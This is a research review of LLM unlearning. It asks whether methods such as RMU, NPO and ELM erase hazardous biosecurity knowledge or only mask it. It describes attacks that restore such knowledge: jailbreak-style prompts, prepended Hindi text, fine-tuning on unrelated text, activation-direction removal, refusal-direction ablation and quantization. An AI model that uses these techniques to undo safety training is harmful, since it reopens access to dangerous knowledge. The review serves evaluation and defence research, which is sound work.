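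*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) first compared six methods on ordinary questions, using the small model Llama-3.2-3B. Its main measure, forget quality, is close to 1 when the unlearned model behaves much like the reference model. Two of the methods work through the prompt rather than the weights, and their forget quality fell below 0.01 when removing twenty authors. NPO and two related methods, SimNPO and AltPO, stayed above 0.9 throughout. RMU ranged from 0.47 to 0.77.

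Only the four fine-tuning methods were included in the adversarial test, which covered two authors and forty questions. A second language model wrote eight kinds of prompt, including role-play, claims of authority and hypothetical questions, and rewrote the prompts that failed. A third model compared each reply with the reference answer and gave the reply a leakage score from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

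| Method | Forget quality | Average attack success, % | Direct questions, % | Multiple choice, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 | 77.5 | 47.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 45.0 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 70.0 |

The model without unlearning averaged 87.5%. The direct questions suggest that clever wording accounts for only part of this seemingly damning comparison. A direct prompt did little more than ask for a full factual answer, yet for three of the four methods it succeeded more often than the average attack. Forget quality is a statistical comparison with a reference model, while attack success depends on whether a judge finds part of the answer in a written reply, so some of the gap between the two scores must come from the difference in what they measure.

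### What counted as a recovery

The 0.2 threshold is generous, and the automatic judge made errors both above and below it. One of the researchers read ten replies without seeing the scores and agreed with the judge on seven. In one case, an invented author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The model's reply gave their jobs as architect and journalist, but still scored 0.739. Another reply contained the right answer but scored 0.190, just below the threshold. The researchers chose the ten replies to cover a range of cases, so the three errors can't be used to estimate the error rate for the whole test.

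A correct answer may also be a guess. Gupta and colleagues' leading example is a prompt that got SimNPO's model to give Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace, Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from his surname. In the ten audited replies, another model correctly identified him as male, which could be guessed from his first name. Another question was how an author's LGBTQ+ identity had influenced his work. The model replied that he explored identity and inclusivity and used diverse characters. The researcher counted this as a partial leak, although the question had supplied most of what the model needed.

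Other replies are much harder to explain as guesses. After unlearning with NPO, the model reproduced a whole sentence about how a father's artistic skills and a mother's sociological expertise had shaped their son's writing. Also, if most successes came from guessing the answers to easy questions, the same questions should have leaked under every method, but the leakage scores for different methods were only weakly correlated (at most 0.29).

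Running the same attacks on a model that had never learned about the two authors would show how much the guesses matter, but Gupta and colleagues report no such comparison. Suppose that model scored 60%, through lucky guesses and a lenient judge. NPO would then have closed over half the gap between the model without unlearning, which scored 87.5%, and one that knew nothing about the authors. If it scored 10%, NPO would have closed less than a fifth of the gap. The published figures are compatible with either score.

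Studies that use other prompts and measures report very different recovery rates, so a rate means little unless the attack and scoring rule are also given. *BLADE* (2026) reports jailbreak success rates of 2% to 22.5% against NPO on TOFU, using a smaller Llama model and two prompt templates. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports recovery rates for a variant of NPO that range from 39.6% for paraphrases to 53.6% for jailbreaks.

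The low leakage in other languages should also be interpreted cautiously. Gupta and colleagues translated the forty questions into seven languages and found leakage in 33 of 1,116 replies, or 2.95%. But in this test they asked plain questions without attacks, and they replaced the judge with a word-overlap score, using a threshold of 0.3. If the program compared replies with English reference answers, a correct reply in Arabic would have scored near zero. They also give no rate for the model before unlearning. That model had learned about the authors from English text and may never have been able to answer in Hindi.

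Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) tested languages more systematically in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*. They extended TOFU to five languages and varied the language in which the model learned the facts, unlearned them and answered questions. Forgetting carried over very unevenly between languages, and most strongly between those that share a script and belong to the same family. A low score in one foreign language therefore does not reliably predict low scores in others.

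### The question stays the same and Hindi comes first

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, found a much clearer case of knowledge coming back, and also several methods where none came back. They tested eight methods on WMDP's biosecurity questions. They turned the questions into conversations and poems, translated them, replaced technical terms, and put irrelevant text in front of them.

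The method that failed was ELM, short for Erasure of Language Memory. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, designed it partly because they thought the Harry Potter technique left too much knowledge behind. ELM uses the model's own idea of how an expert and a novice would write about a subject. For each possible next token $x$, it sets a new target probability:

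$$P_{\text{erased}}(x) \propto P(x)\left(\frac{P(x \mid \text{novice})}{P(x \mid \text{expert})}\right)^{\eta}$$

$P(x)$ is the original model's probability for the token, the fraction compares the token's probabilities when the text is introduced as a novice's and as an expert's, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the change. With $\eta = 1$, a token that is four times as likely under the expert introduction has its weight cut to a quarter. Fine-tuning then moves the model towards these targets on the unwanted subject, while a second term in the loss keeps its predictions on other text the same.

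This worked well on the standard test. Gandikota and colleagues lowered Zephyr-7B's biosecurity score from 64.4% to 29.7%, while its MMLU score fell by about two points, and reported strong resistance to adversarial attacks. But when Jang, Hossain and colleagues put irrelevant Hindi text before the questions, the unlearned model's accuracy rose from around 30% to 57.3%. The original model scored 66.5%. Corrected for guessing, these scores mean the unlearned model could answer about 7% of the questions without the Hindi text and 43% with it, compared with 55% for the original model.

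This is better evidence of masking than most of the TOFU results. The Hindi text contained no biology, so it couldn't have supplied the answers, and the rise is far too large to be chance. Nobody has established why adding the Hindi text works. Jang, Hossain and colleagues suggest that how the model splits Hindi into tokens may disrupt the suppression it learned. ELM's training target also allows for this result, because it specifies how the model should write about the subject, and a model can write like a novice while retaining expert knowledge.

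RMU and TAR, a method designed to withstand later fine-tuning, held up under all these changes. The TAR model had also lost general ability, which may be partly why it failed the reworded questions. The RMU model kept most of its general ability but often couldn't produce a usable answer. Only 40% of its replies were one of the four answer letters, and about 40% of those were right. Jang, Hossain and colleagues credited each unusable reply with the 25% expected from guessing, which brings its accuracy to 31%.

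Formatting may also partly explain some earlier reports of recovered knowledge. Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested RMU and an older method in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* and reported that simple changes to the prompt raised accuracy by up to 1,750%. A rise that large multiplies the score by 18.5, so the starting score can't have been higher than 5.4%. If the questions had four options, as WMDP's do, a model that guessed would have scored 25%. The low starting score would then mostly reflect answers in the wrong form, and much of the rise could come from getting the model to name a letter at all.

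RMU was the weakest of the four methods under attack on TOFU, yet among the most resistant on biology. The models, questions and scoring all differed, so the two results don't contradict each other. RMU had also done less well on TOFU before any attack. It may also matter that the models learned the biology in their first training and the facts about TOFU's invented authors in later fine-tuning. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* warns that tests on facts added later may overestimate how reliable unlearning is, although its evidence comes from one dataset. Such an overestimate would make RMU look better on TOFU than on biology, but it looked worse.

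### A block on the whole subject

If unlearning has taught a model to go wrong whenever a question concerns viruses, it will also go wrong when the question is put in verse, in conversation or in translation, as long as the model can still recognise the subject. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) describes a block of this kind, in which text about cybersecurity sets off noise that spoils the model's answer without removing the knowledge.

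Testers can try more prompts and keep the best result. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) scores each method by the highest accuracy that any of a varied set of jailbreaks achieves. This suits a safety test, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works. It also inflates the score a little, since a model that only guesses will usually beat the 25% expected by chance on its best of many attempts. The result still covers only the prompts that testers thought to try.

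Suslik and colleagues' results show that a failed quiz may be weak evidence that a model has lost the knowledge being tested. RMU lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on four-option questions to 22.8%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then fine-tuned unlearned models on a small set of paragraphs about the removed subjects, and accuracy for the earlier methods they tested rose to between 70% and 76%. Some of that knowledge may have been in the weights all along, but the models may also have learned some of the answers from the paragraphs, which covered the same subjects as the quiz.

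## Hazardous-knowledge models that recover without being taught

To avoid the problem with Suslik and colleagues' paragraphs, other researchers have fine-tuned unlearned models on text that doesn't contain the answers, or changed the models without any text. They have often used models unlearned with RMU, which new methods are still often compared with. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower WMDP scores than RMU's on two small models, with slightly higher MMLU scores.

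### How RMU scrambles activations

Li and colleagues based RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) on their experimental observation that later layers have trouble processing unusually large activations from an early layer. RMU fine-tunes a model to produce such activations on hazardous text and, ideally, nowhere else.

The training program first draws a random list of numbers $\mathbf{u}$, as long as the output of one chosen layer, and scales it to length 1. It keeps $\mathbf{u}$ fixed from then on and multiplies it by a constant $c$ to get a target. For each token $t$ of a hazardous text $x_f$, it measures how far the layer's output is from the target:

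$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\|_2^2\right]$$

$M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the layer's output in the model under training, and $L_f$ is the number of tokens in the text. For each token of a harmless text $x_r$, which has $L_r$ tokens, the program measures how far the output has drifted from that of a frozen copy of the original model:

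$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

It then adjusts the weights to lower $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ sets how much the harmless text counts.

Suppose the layer output only two numbers per token, with $\mathbf{u} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $c = 10$. The target would be $(6, 8)$ for every hazardous token. A token with output $(1, -2)$ would add $5^2 + 10^2 = 125$ to the sum, and training would push its output towards $(6, 8)$. If training reached the target exactly, the names of two different viruses would reach the next layer as the same two numbers, and later layers could not distinguish them.

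Li and colleagues found that changing the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it was enough. Their hazardous text consisted of biology papers and cybersecurity documents from GitHub, and they never trained on the WMDP questions. For the harmless text they used Wikipedia articles, because training on text closer to the hazardous subjects tended to make the model relearn them. They didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the damage to general ability.

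RMU worked about as well on two larger models as it had on Zephyr-7B.

| Accuracy in % | Biosecurity, before | after | Cybersecurity, before | after | MMLU, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | 75.3 | 30.7 | 49.7 | 29.0 | 72.6 | 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 | 34.0 | 52.0 | 30.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 |

Li and colleagues argue from two further tests that RMU does more than mask knowledge. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's activations, on half of the questions. On the other half, the probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. They also ran GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that makes a model answer. GCG got answers from the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but the RMU version still produced gibberish after 2,500.

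However, they wrote that because the method changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". The probes can't settle this, because they read activations, which RMU is designed to scramble. If the facts are in weights that RMU didn't change, a probe will find nothing even though the facts are still there.

### Ten samples and 400 answers

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B and compared it with two versions they trained themselves, one with NPO and one with DPO. They used DPO, which trains a model to prefer one reply to another, to teach the model to prefer refusals to answers on the hazardous subjects. The DPO version served as an example of ordinary safety training, which researchers already knew was easy to undo.

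They then fine-tuned each model on 5 to 1,000 text samples from the forget set, the retain set or Wikipedia. The retain set contains material such as general biology and by definition doesn't overlap with the forget set. They also tried three ways of getting answers without further training. The original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4%.

| Biosecurity accuracy in % | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery attempt | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
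| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set samples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set samples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Removing a direction from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Text placed before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |

Fine-tuning on ten samples without hazardous content closed 92% of the gap between the RMU model and the original, compared with 80% for the refusal-trained model and 66% for the NPO model. By this measure, RMU was easier to undo than the refusal training it was supposed to improve on. MMLU scores fell by less than two points. With 1,000 samples, all three models recovered completely.

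Removing a direction changes no weights. Łucki and colleagues averaged the difference between the original model's activations and the unlearned model's on forget-set questions, which gave them one direction $\mathbf{r}$ for each layer. While the model ran, they replaced each activation $\mathbf{a}$ with

$$\mathbf{a} - (\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{r})\,\mathbf{r}$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ has length 1. In the two-number example, suppose RMU only adds the target to the old activation, turning $(1, -2)$ into $(7, 6)$. Taking out the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ leaves $(1.6, -1.2)$, which is exactly what remains of $(1, -2)$ after the same operation. A real layer puts out thousands of numbers, so losing one direction costs little. But if RMU replaced the old activation with $(6, 8)$, the operation would leave $(0, 0)$, and no answer could come back. The RMU model's full recovery suggests that its training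 had mostly piled noise on top of the useful activations.

This also explains why reading the activations had recovered so little. Łucki and colleagues applied a similar technique, the logit lens, to the RMU model and got at most 31.8% of the answers from any layer, because the noise hid answers that the model could still produce once the noise was gone. They add that standard GCG works poorly when the activations are noisy, so its failure against RMU was misleading. Their own version, which searches for text that stops the model from recognising a hazardous subject, raised the RMU model's score to 53.9%.

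NPO was the most resistant of the three in every test except the logit lens. Łucki and colleagues see this as a sign of deeper unlearning, although their NPO model also lost more general ability than the RMU model. NPO lowered the original model's MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%.

### School mathematics and a failed refusal test

General biology is not ideal for a test that depends on unrelated text, because it is too close to virology. In 2026, one researcher used a more distant subject, fine-tuning six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The original model scored 73.2% on biosecurity.

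Ren and colleagues describe GradDiff as combining gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. IDK-AP trains a model to reply that it doesn't know. ILU is an addition to other methods, meant to help unlearning survive later fine-tuning.

| Accuracy in % | Biosecurity, before | after | MMLU, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 69.5 | 62.5 | 59.2 |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0 | 57.8 | 65.3 | 59.4 |
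| NPO | 26.8 | 49.3 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2 | 44.3 | 54.7 | 57.1 |
| GradDiff | 26.4 | 54.1 | 24.9 | 54.7 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 | 40.4 | 47.3 | 41.1 |

Fine-tuning on the mathematics problems closed 92% of the gap for RMU, the same share that the ten samples closed on Zephyr-7B. The other results are harder to interpret. Both NPO models wrote incoherent text, so their higher scores may come more from a change in which answer letter they favoured than from usable knowledge. GradDiff had also reduced the model's MMLU score to chance, and the fine-tuning restored both scores together. IDK-AP's score barely changed, although teaching a model to decline to answer sounds like the shallowest of these methods.

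The same researcher tested whether the models scored low because they refused to answer. In many chat models, refusal depends largely on a single direction in the activations, and removing that direction stops the refusals. The researcher found a usable direction in only one of the six models, RMU with ILU. Removing it cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but the biosecurity score didn't rise, and the 95% confidence interval excluded any gain above 1.4 points. Refusal therefore didn't explain this model's low score. The other five couldn't be tested this way because they either had no clean refusal direction or were too badly damaged.

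### Lorem ipsum and the names of invented authors

Researchers use the term "benign relearning" for a model's recovery of unlearned knowledge after training on harmless text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hu and colleagues made a model unlearn a passage of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* and then fine-tuned it on machine-written descriptions of the characters. The descriptions gave only general facts, such as Harry's date of birth, yet the model then reproduced the passage.

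Hu and colleagues thought the shared topic was responsible for the recovery. In a benchmark called BLUR, they fine-tuned unlearned models on text closely related, loosely related, or unrelated to the removed subject, and recovery was strongest with the closest text. Yoon and colleagues object that the three texts differed in length, so longer texts gave the model more training steps. When they gave each text the same number of steps and took the best score reached during training, most of the difference disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even lorem ipsum, a meaningless placeholder text, worked about as well as passages about Harry.

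They suggest that what matters is shared syntax, meaning the surface form of the sentences. They measure it by counting the single-character edits $d$ needed to turn one text into another:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

"Cat" and "cart" differ by one insertion, so their similarity is $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$. This measure is crude, and in the BLUR data for Harry Potter, the three texts had similarities of 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18, a range too narrow to explain much.

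Their own experiment on TOFU is much more convincing. They made a model unlearn ten of the invented authors, then tested whether further training brought back the authors' full names. They trained some models on other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born, which had a similarity of 0.23 to the test questions. They trained others on full-name questions about different authors, which had a similarity of 0.45. In one set of results, 47 steps of training on the same authors recovered none of the names, while 23 steps on full-name questions about other authors recovered 80%.

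The result is even more surprising because the questions about the same authors contained the names the model was supposed to produce, while the questions about other authors contained none of them.

Yoon and colleagues explain this by dividing an answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name that follows. All the answers in the forget set shared similar templates, so unlearning suppressed the templates much more than the names. To check this, they gave the unlearned model the question and the opening words of the answer, without changing any weights. It supplied the right name about 90% of the time, so it had mostly lost the ability to begin the answer.

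They also tried biology, using Zephyr-7B unlearned with gradient ascent and a passage about two enzymes that help regulate blood pressure. They rewrote the passage with absurd words such as "caravans" and "kayaks" in place of the answers. About 24 steps of training on this nonsense restored the model's answers almost to their original level. Training on nonsense in the form of the test questions restored much less. The test had only five questions, though, and the rewritten passage still named one of the enzymes, so the experiment didn't completely separate the effect of syntax from that of topic.

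The syntax explanation fits the invented names better than it fits RMU, which Yoon and colleagues didn't include in their main comparisons. Fine-tuning on school mathematics problems restored most of the RMU model's score, even though those problems look nothing like the biology papers the model was trained to forget. Probably almost any ordinary fine-tuning disturbs the changes to those three layers enough for the old activations to return.

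### Rounding the weights

Recovery can also happen without any training data. People who run language models on small computers often quantize them, which means storing each weight at lower precision to save memory. A four-bit weight can take only 16 values, so the program rounds each original weight to the nearest of those values.

Suppose quantization rounds each weight to the nearest 0.1. A weight is 0.412 in the original model, and unlearning has moved it to 0.409. Both round to 0.4, so quantization cancels the change. If the same happens to most of the weights, the quantized unlearned model will be nearly identical to a quantized copy of the original and will answer as the original would.

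Rounding cancels some small changes and enlarges others. A weight that moves from 0.452 to 0.449 crosses the boundary at 0.45, so it rounds to 0.4, while the original rounds to 0.5. The change of 0.003 becomes a change of 0.1. If weights are spread evenly between the available values, this will happen to about 3% of them, since $0.003/0.1 = 0.03$. The other 97% round to the same values they would have without unlearning. Only an experiment can show whether the knowledge returns as well.

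Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues ran such experiments in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024). They studied methods that, like RMU, include a term to protect general ability. The unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision, and 83% after four-bit quantization. Protecting general ability probably contributes to this recovery, because the safest way to preserve everything else is to change each weight very little.

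### Leaked answers and repaired formats

Training on arithmetic problems doesn't teach a model virology, and rounding its weights adds no facts to them. If a model answers hundreds of questions on the removed subject correctly after either treatment, most of what it needed must already have been in its weights. These recoveries are therefore much stronger evidence of masking than a recovery after training on the removed subject.

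Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it could in principle rebuild a missing part of what the answers depend on. Experiments that left the weights unchanged avoid this problem, as does one that only deleted weights. Łucki and colleagues traced the RMU model's loss of performance to 0.9% of its weights, and when they removed those weights, its score rose to 54.0%. It is hard to see how deleting weights could add knowledge to a model.

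The inference still depends on the harmless text not containing the answers and on a higher score reflecting knowledge. Yoon and colleagues tested the first assumption by fine-tuning a reference model on the same two sets of questions. This model had learned about TOFU's other 190 authors but never about these ten. It never produced any of the ten names, so the names that the unlearned model recovered had come from its earlier training.

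Łucki and colleagues had no version of Zephyr-7B that had never learned the biology, so they couldn't run this control. The size of the recovery makes up for much of its absence. Accuracy on WMDP's 1,273 biosecurity questions rose from 29.9% to 61.6%, or about 400 more right answers. Ten samples of text could hardly have contained them all, even if some of the general biology was useful. The direction they removed from the activations came partly from the original model, but it was the same for every question, so it couldn't have supplied the separate answers either. They also describe a version of the technique that doesn't need the original model.

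The second assumption is weaker. Fine-tuning may teach a model to handle a test again, as it evidently did for GradDiff, but a model that has learned only to name a letter will still be guessing. To reach 54%, it must know many of the answers or be good at ruling out the wrong ones. If a model fails because it can no longer answer in the right form, and succeeds once fine-tuning repairs the form, its knowledge was masked. Format repair could explain the recovery without masking only if it could raise the score by itself, and on a multiple-choice test it can't raise it much.

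Scores for written answers give less protection against mistaking other improvements for recovered knowledge. In their BLUR experiments, Yoon and colleagues measured how much of the original model's wording reappeared in each reply. A model that has stopped writing gibberish will share more words with the original even if it gets the facts wrong. This may partly explain why lorem ipsum did so well. In another of their tests, question-and-answer pairs about Frodo Baggins and Sherlock Holmes sometimes raised a model's Harry Potter score above the original's. A model can't recover more than it had, so the pairs must have taught it something about answering questions. The TOFU test is safer because it counted only exact full names.

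Choosing the right letter also doesn't guarantee a useful answer. Łucki and colleagues found that text placed before the question could restore the models' ability to converse as well as their test scores, but the replies were often wrong and overconfident. The researcher who worked on the Llama models removed a direction from two RMU models, then read samples of the explanations they gave with newly correct answers. Only 40% to 47% of the explanations supported the chosen option. For questions the models had answered correctly all along, the figure was only 60% to 63%, so unlearning had damaged their reasoning more generally. An attacker would get less from these models than you would expect from their recovered scores, at least until further fine-tuning.

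### Proposed remedies

Yoon and colleagues propose to fix the problem with templates by varying them. Before unlearning, they had GPT-4o rewrite the forget-set questions in many forms, so that the model couldn't lower its loss mainly by suppressing one way of starting an answer. This cut the similarity between the forget set and the full-name questions about other authors from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the varied questions, those full-name questions no longer brought back any names. Supplying the opening words of the answer retrieved 30% of the names after 25 steps of unlearning and none later.

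The change also did less damage to the model's knowledge of the authors it was supposed to remember. Its average score on questions about them was 0.31, compared with 0.16 after unlearning on the original questions. The results are promising for ten invented authors, but the test was a little easy. The full-name questions no longer resembled what the model had unlearned, and a determined attacker would write new ones that did. Biological knowledge can also be expressed in so many forms that a developer would have trouble varying all of them.

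To keep quantization from undoing unlearning, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues suggest larger changes to fewer weights. Their method finds the parts of the model most involved with the forget set and trains them at a higher learning rate, so that the changes are big enough to survive rounding. But bigger changes are more likely to damage general ability, which is why developers kept them small.

Łucki and colleagues advise against adding random noise to any model whose weights will be public. They think it is more promising to target the directions that correspond to harmful knowledge, or to find and alter that knowledge in the weights. They also suggest combining such methods with gradient ascent, because NPO resisted their attacks well, but they didn't test these ideas. ILU helped RMU in the mathematics experiment, where the biosecurity score recovered to 57.8% instead of 69.5%. Even after allowing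 for guesses, the model could still answer more than 40% of the questions.

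## Held-out facts: telling recall from relearning

If an unlearned model answers correctly after fine-tuning on the papers it was meant to forget, the fine-tuning may have taught it the answers. Fine-tuning on school mathematics avoids this problem, but a model that still fails after that might recover the knowledge when trained on something closer to the subject. Researchers therefore want training data that resembles the removed material but doesn't contain the answers.

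### Kent's two accidents

Philosophers of memory have the same problem with people. In *Remembering*, Martin and Deutscher (1966) describe a man called Kent who is in an accident and tells his friend Gray about it. Kent then loses all memory of it in a second accident, and Gray repeats Kent's account to him. After a while Kent forgets that conversation, but he can still describe the first accident. His description is accurate and comes from his own experience by way of Gray, but he still doesn't remember the accident, because he has learned about it a second time.

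Martin and Deutscher therefore require more than a causal link between an experience and a later description. The experience must have left a memory trace, a state in the person that helps to produce what he says now. Someone who needs a prompt to recall a holiday, such as a friend mentioning the beach, is still remembering it, provided the trace helps to produce his description of the hotel. Robins (2016), in *Representing the past*, adds that Martin and Deutscher took traces to be structural analogues of past events, meaning that details of the event correspond to details in the trace, roughly as the music on a record corresponds to its groove.

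### What Ebbinghaus saved

A trace can survive without being strong enough for recall. Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), compared our knowledge of such traces to our knowledge that there are stars below the horizon, which we infer from their effects. He learned lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited, and timed himself learning them again. Murre and Chessa (2023), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, give his measure, savings, as

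$$Q(t) = \frac{L - L_t}{L}$$

where $L$ is the time he first needed to learn the list and $L_t$ is the time he needed to relearn it after a delay $t$. Savings are 0 if relearning takes as long as learning did, and 1 if he still knows the whole list. After 24 hours, Ebbinghaus's savings were 0.337. For a set of lists that had taken 1,270 seconds to learn, this would mean relearning them in about 842.

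In another experiment, he stopped after eight repetitions of each list, about a quarter of what he needed for a perfect recitation. The next day he learned the lists 103 seconds faster than lists he had never seen. A recall test might have shown no effect from those eight repetitions.

Murre and Chessa show when savings equal the share of a memory that has survived. Suppose each second of study adds the same amount $\nu$ to the memory's strength, so that a recitation requires a strength of $\nu L$. If a share $f$ is left after the delay, relearning has to supply the rest:

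$$\nu L = f\nu L + \nu L_t$$

Dividing by $\nu L$ and rearranging gives $f = (L - L_t)/L$, which is the formula for savings. A prediction based on the assumption explained 99.75% of the variance in Ebbinghaus's relearning times. If learning isn't linear, though, saving half the time needn't mean that half the memory survived. People also get better at learning syllables in general, which shortens the second round even if they remember nothing of the list. Ebbinghaus practised for a long time beforehand to reduce this effect.

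### The anamnesis index

Nobody can time how long a language model first took to learn virology, because it learned virology along with everything else. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, get around this by timing a reference model that never had the removed data. They call their measure the anamnesis index, from the Greek word for recollection:

$$\text{AIN} = \frac{rt(M_u, M_{orig}, \alpha)}{rt(M_s, M_{orig}, \alpha)}$$

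$M_u$ is the unlearned model, $M_s$ the reference model, and $M_{orig}$ the model before unlearning. $rt$ is the number of training steps a model needs to come within $\alpha$ percent of the original model's accuracy on the removed data. Chundawat and colleagues recommend a margin of 5% to 10%. They had noticed that some unlearned models regained much of their accuracy in very few steps but took a long time to regain the rest, so timing a full recovery could mislead.

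Here is an example with invented numbers. The original model correctly answers all 100 questions about a removed subject, and the margin is 5%, so the target is 95 correct answers. The reference model reaches the target after 400 steps of training on the answers. One unlearned model needs 60 steps, for an index of $60/400 = 0.15$, and another needs 380, for an index of 0.95. If the reference model's 400 steps stand in for $L$, Ebbinghaus's savings are always 1 minus the index, which gives 0.85 for the first model and 0.05 for the second. The first model has probably kept much of its knowledge, while the second learns almost as slowly as a model that never knew the subject.

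A third model that needed 1,200 steps would have an index of 3, but this wouldn't mean that its knowledge was more thoroughly gone than the reference model's. Chundawat and colleagues suggest that an index far above 1 may mean the method has changed the weights so much that the unlearning becomes detectable. The model may also be damaged, or its developer may have trained it to resist fine-tuning.

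Chundawat and colleagues used two methods to make a small image classifier forget one of ten classes of photograph. The second method trained a new network to imitate the old one and filtered out the unwanted class. Accuracy on that class fell from 87.5% to 5.1% with the first method and to 0% with the second, but the indices differed widely, at 0.11 and 0.81. The first method also cut accuracy on the other nine classes from 84.1% to 20.5%. Even so, the classifier relearned the missing class in about a ninth of the time the reference model took, so this severe damage evidently left much of what it needed.

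The index also failed badly in two other experiments, where it came out at 211 and 212 because the reference model reached the target within one pass through the data, making the denominator tiny. A more basic obstacle for language models is the cost of retraining, which is why Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, didn't calculate the index for their own unlearned models, though they call it popular and say they would find it very interesting.

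### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object to relearning time as a measure for a related reason. Without a reliable baseline, a tester can't tell from the number of relearning steps whether the information was hidden or gone. Their own test doesn't depend on how quickly the model relearns.

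They begin by defining removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949, and the training data had said so. If unlearning really removes this fact, the weights afterwards should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols,

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the correct answer, $\theta$ is the weights after training, and $U$ is the unlearning procedure. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A model that masked the date perfectly would fail this condition, although it would satisfy a definition that compares only outputs. The condition applies only to questions that nobody could answer by guessing from general knowledge.

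Deeb and Roger estimate whether information remains after unlearning by testing the model on facts that the unlearning was supposed to remove, chosen so that none can be inferred from the others. They randomly split these facts into a training set, $T$, and a held-out set, $V$, then fine-tune the unlearned model on $T$ and test it on $V$. If unlearning only masked the facts, fine-tuning on $T$ may also restore access to those in $V$, but if it erased them, fine-tuning on $T$ cannot supply the answers to $V$.

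Suppose a developer teaches a model the birth years of 500 invented people, tries to make it forget all of them, and then fine-tunes it on 400 of those birth years. The test asks for the other 100, with four options per question. Learning that Aidan Li was born in 1965 doesn't help the model work out when Alla Nelles was born. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Correct answers out of 100 | Before fine-tuning on the 400 | After |
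|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98 | 96 |
| Unlearned model, facts masked | 27 | 84 |
| Unlearned model, facts erased | 27 | 28 |
| Model that never learned the facts | 25 | 26 |

The two unlearned models are indistinguishable before fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger summarise such results as a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on $V$ after fine-tuning divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. The masked model's rate is $84/96$, or 88%. The erased model's rate is $28/96$, or 29%, even though it has recovered almost nothing, because guessing also earns points. Subtracting the score of the model that never learned the facts from both the numerator and the denominator corrects for this, giving $58/70$, or 83%, for the masked model and 3% for the erased model.

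### At least 88%

Deeb and Roger ran most of their experiments on Llama 3 8B, with four sets of facts.

| Dataset | Contents | Why one group shouldn't reveal another |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major events in the 20th century | The date of one event rarely gives away another |
| MMLU | General exam questions | The groups share no subjects |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biosecurity and cybersecurity questions | A filter removed near-duplicates and questions that test skills |
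| Random Birthdays | Birth years of invented people | A program chose the years at random |

The model had learned the first three kinds of fact in its original training, and Deeb and Roger taught it the birthdays by fine-tuning. They trained on four groups of 157 questions, tested on a fifth, and averaged the results over two choices of test group.

They tried three unlearning methods: RMU, GradDiff (gradient difference), and random incorrect answer, which trains the model on a false statement for each wrong option. They ran the unlearning on plain statements of the facts, then fine-tuned and tested the model with multiple-choice questions, so that a method couldn't do well by suppressing only one format. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%.

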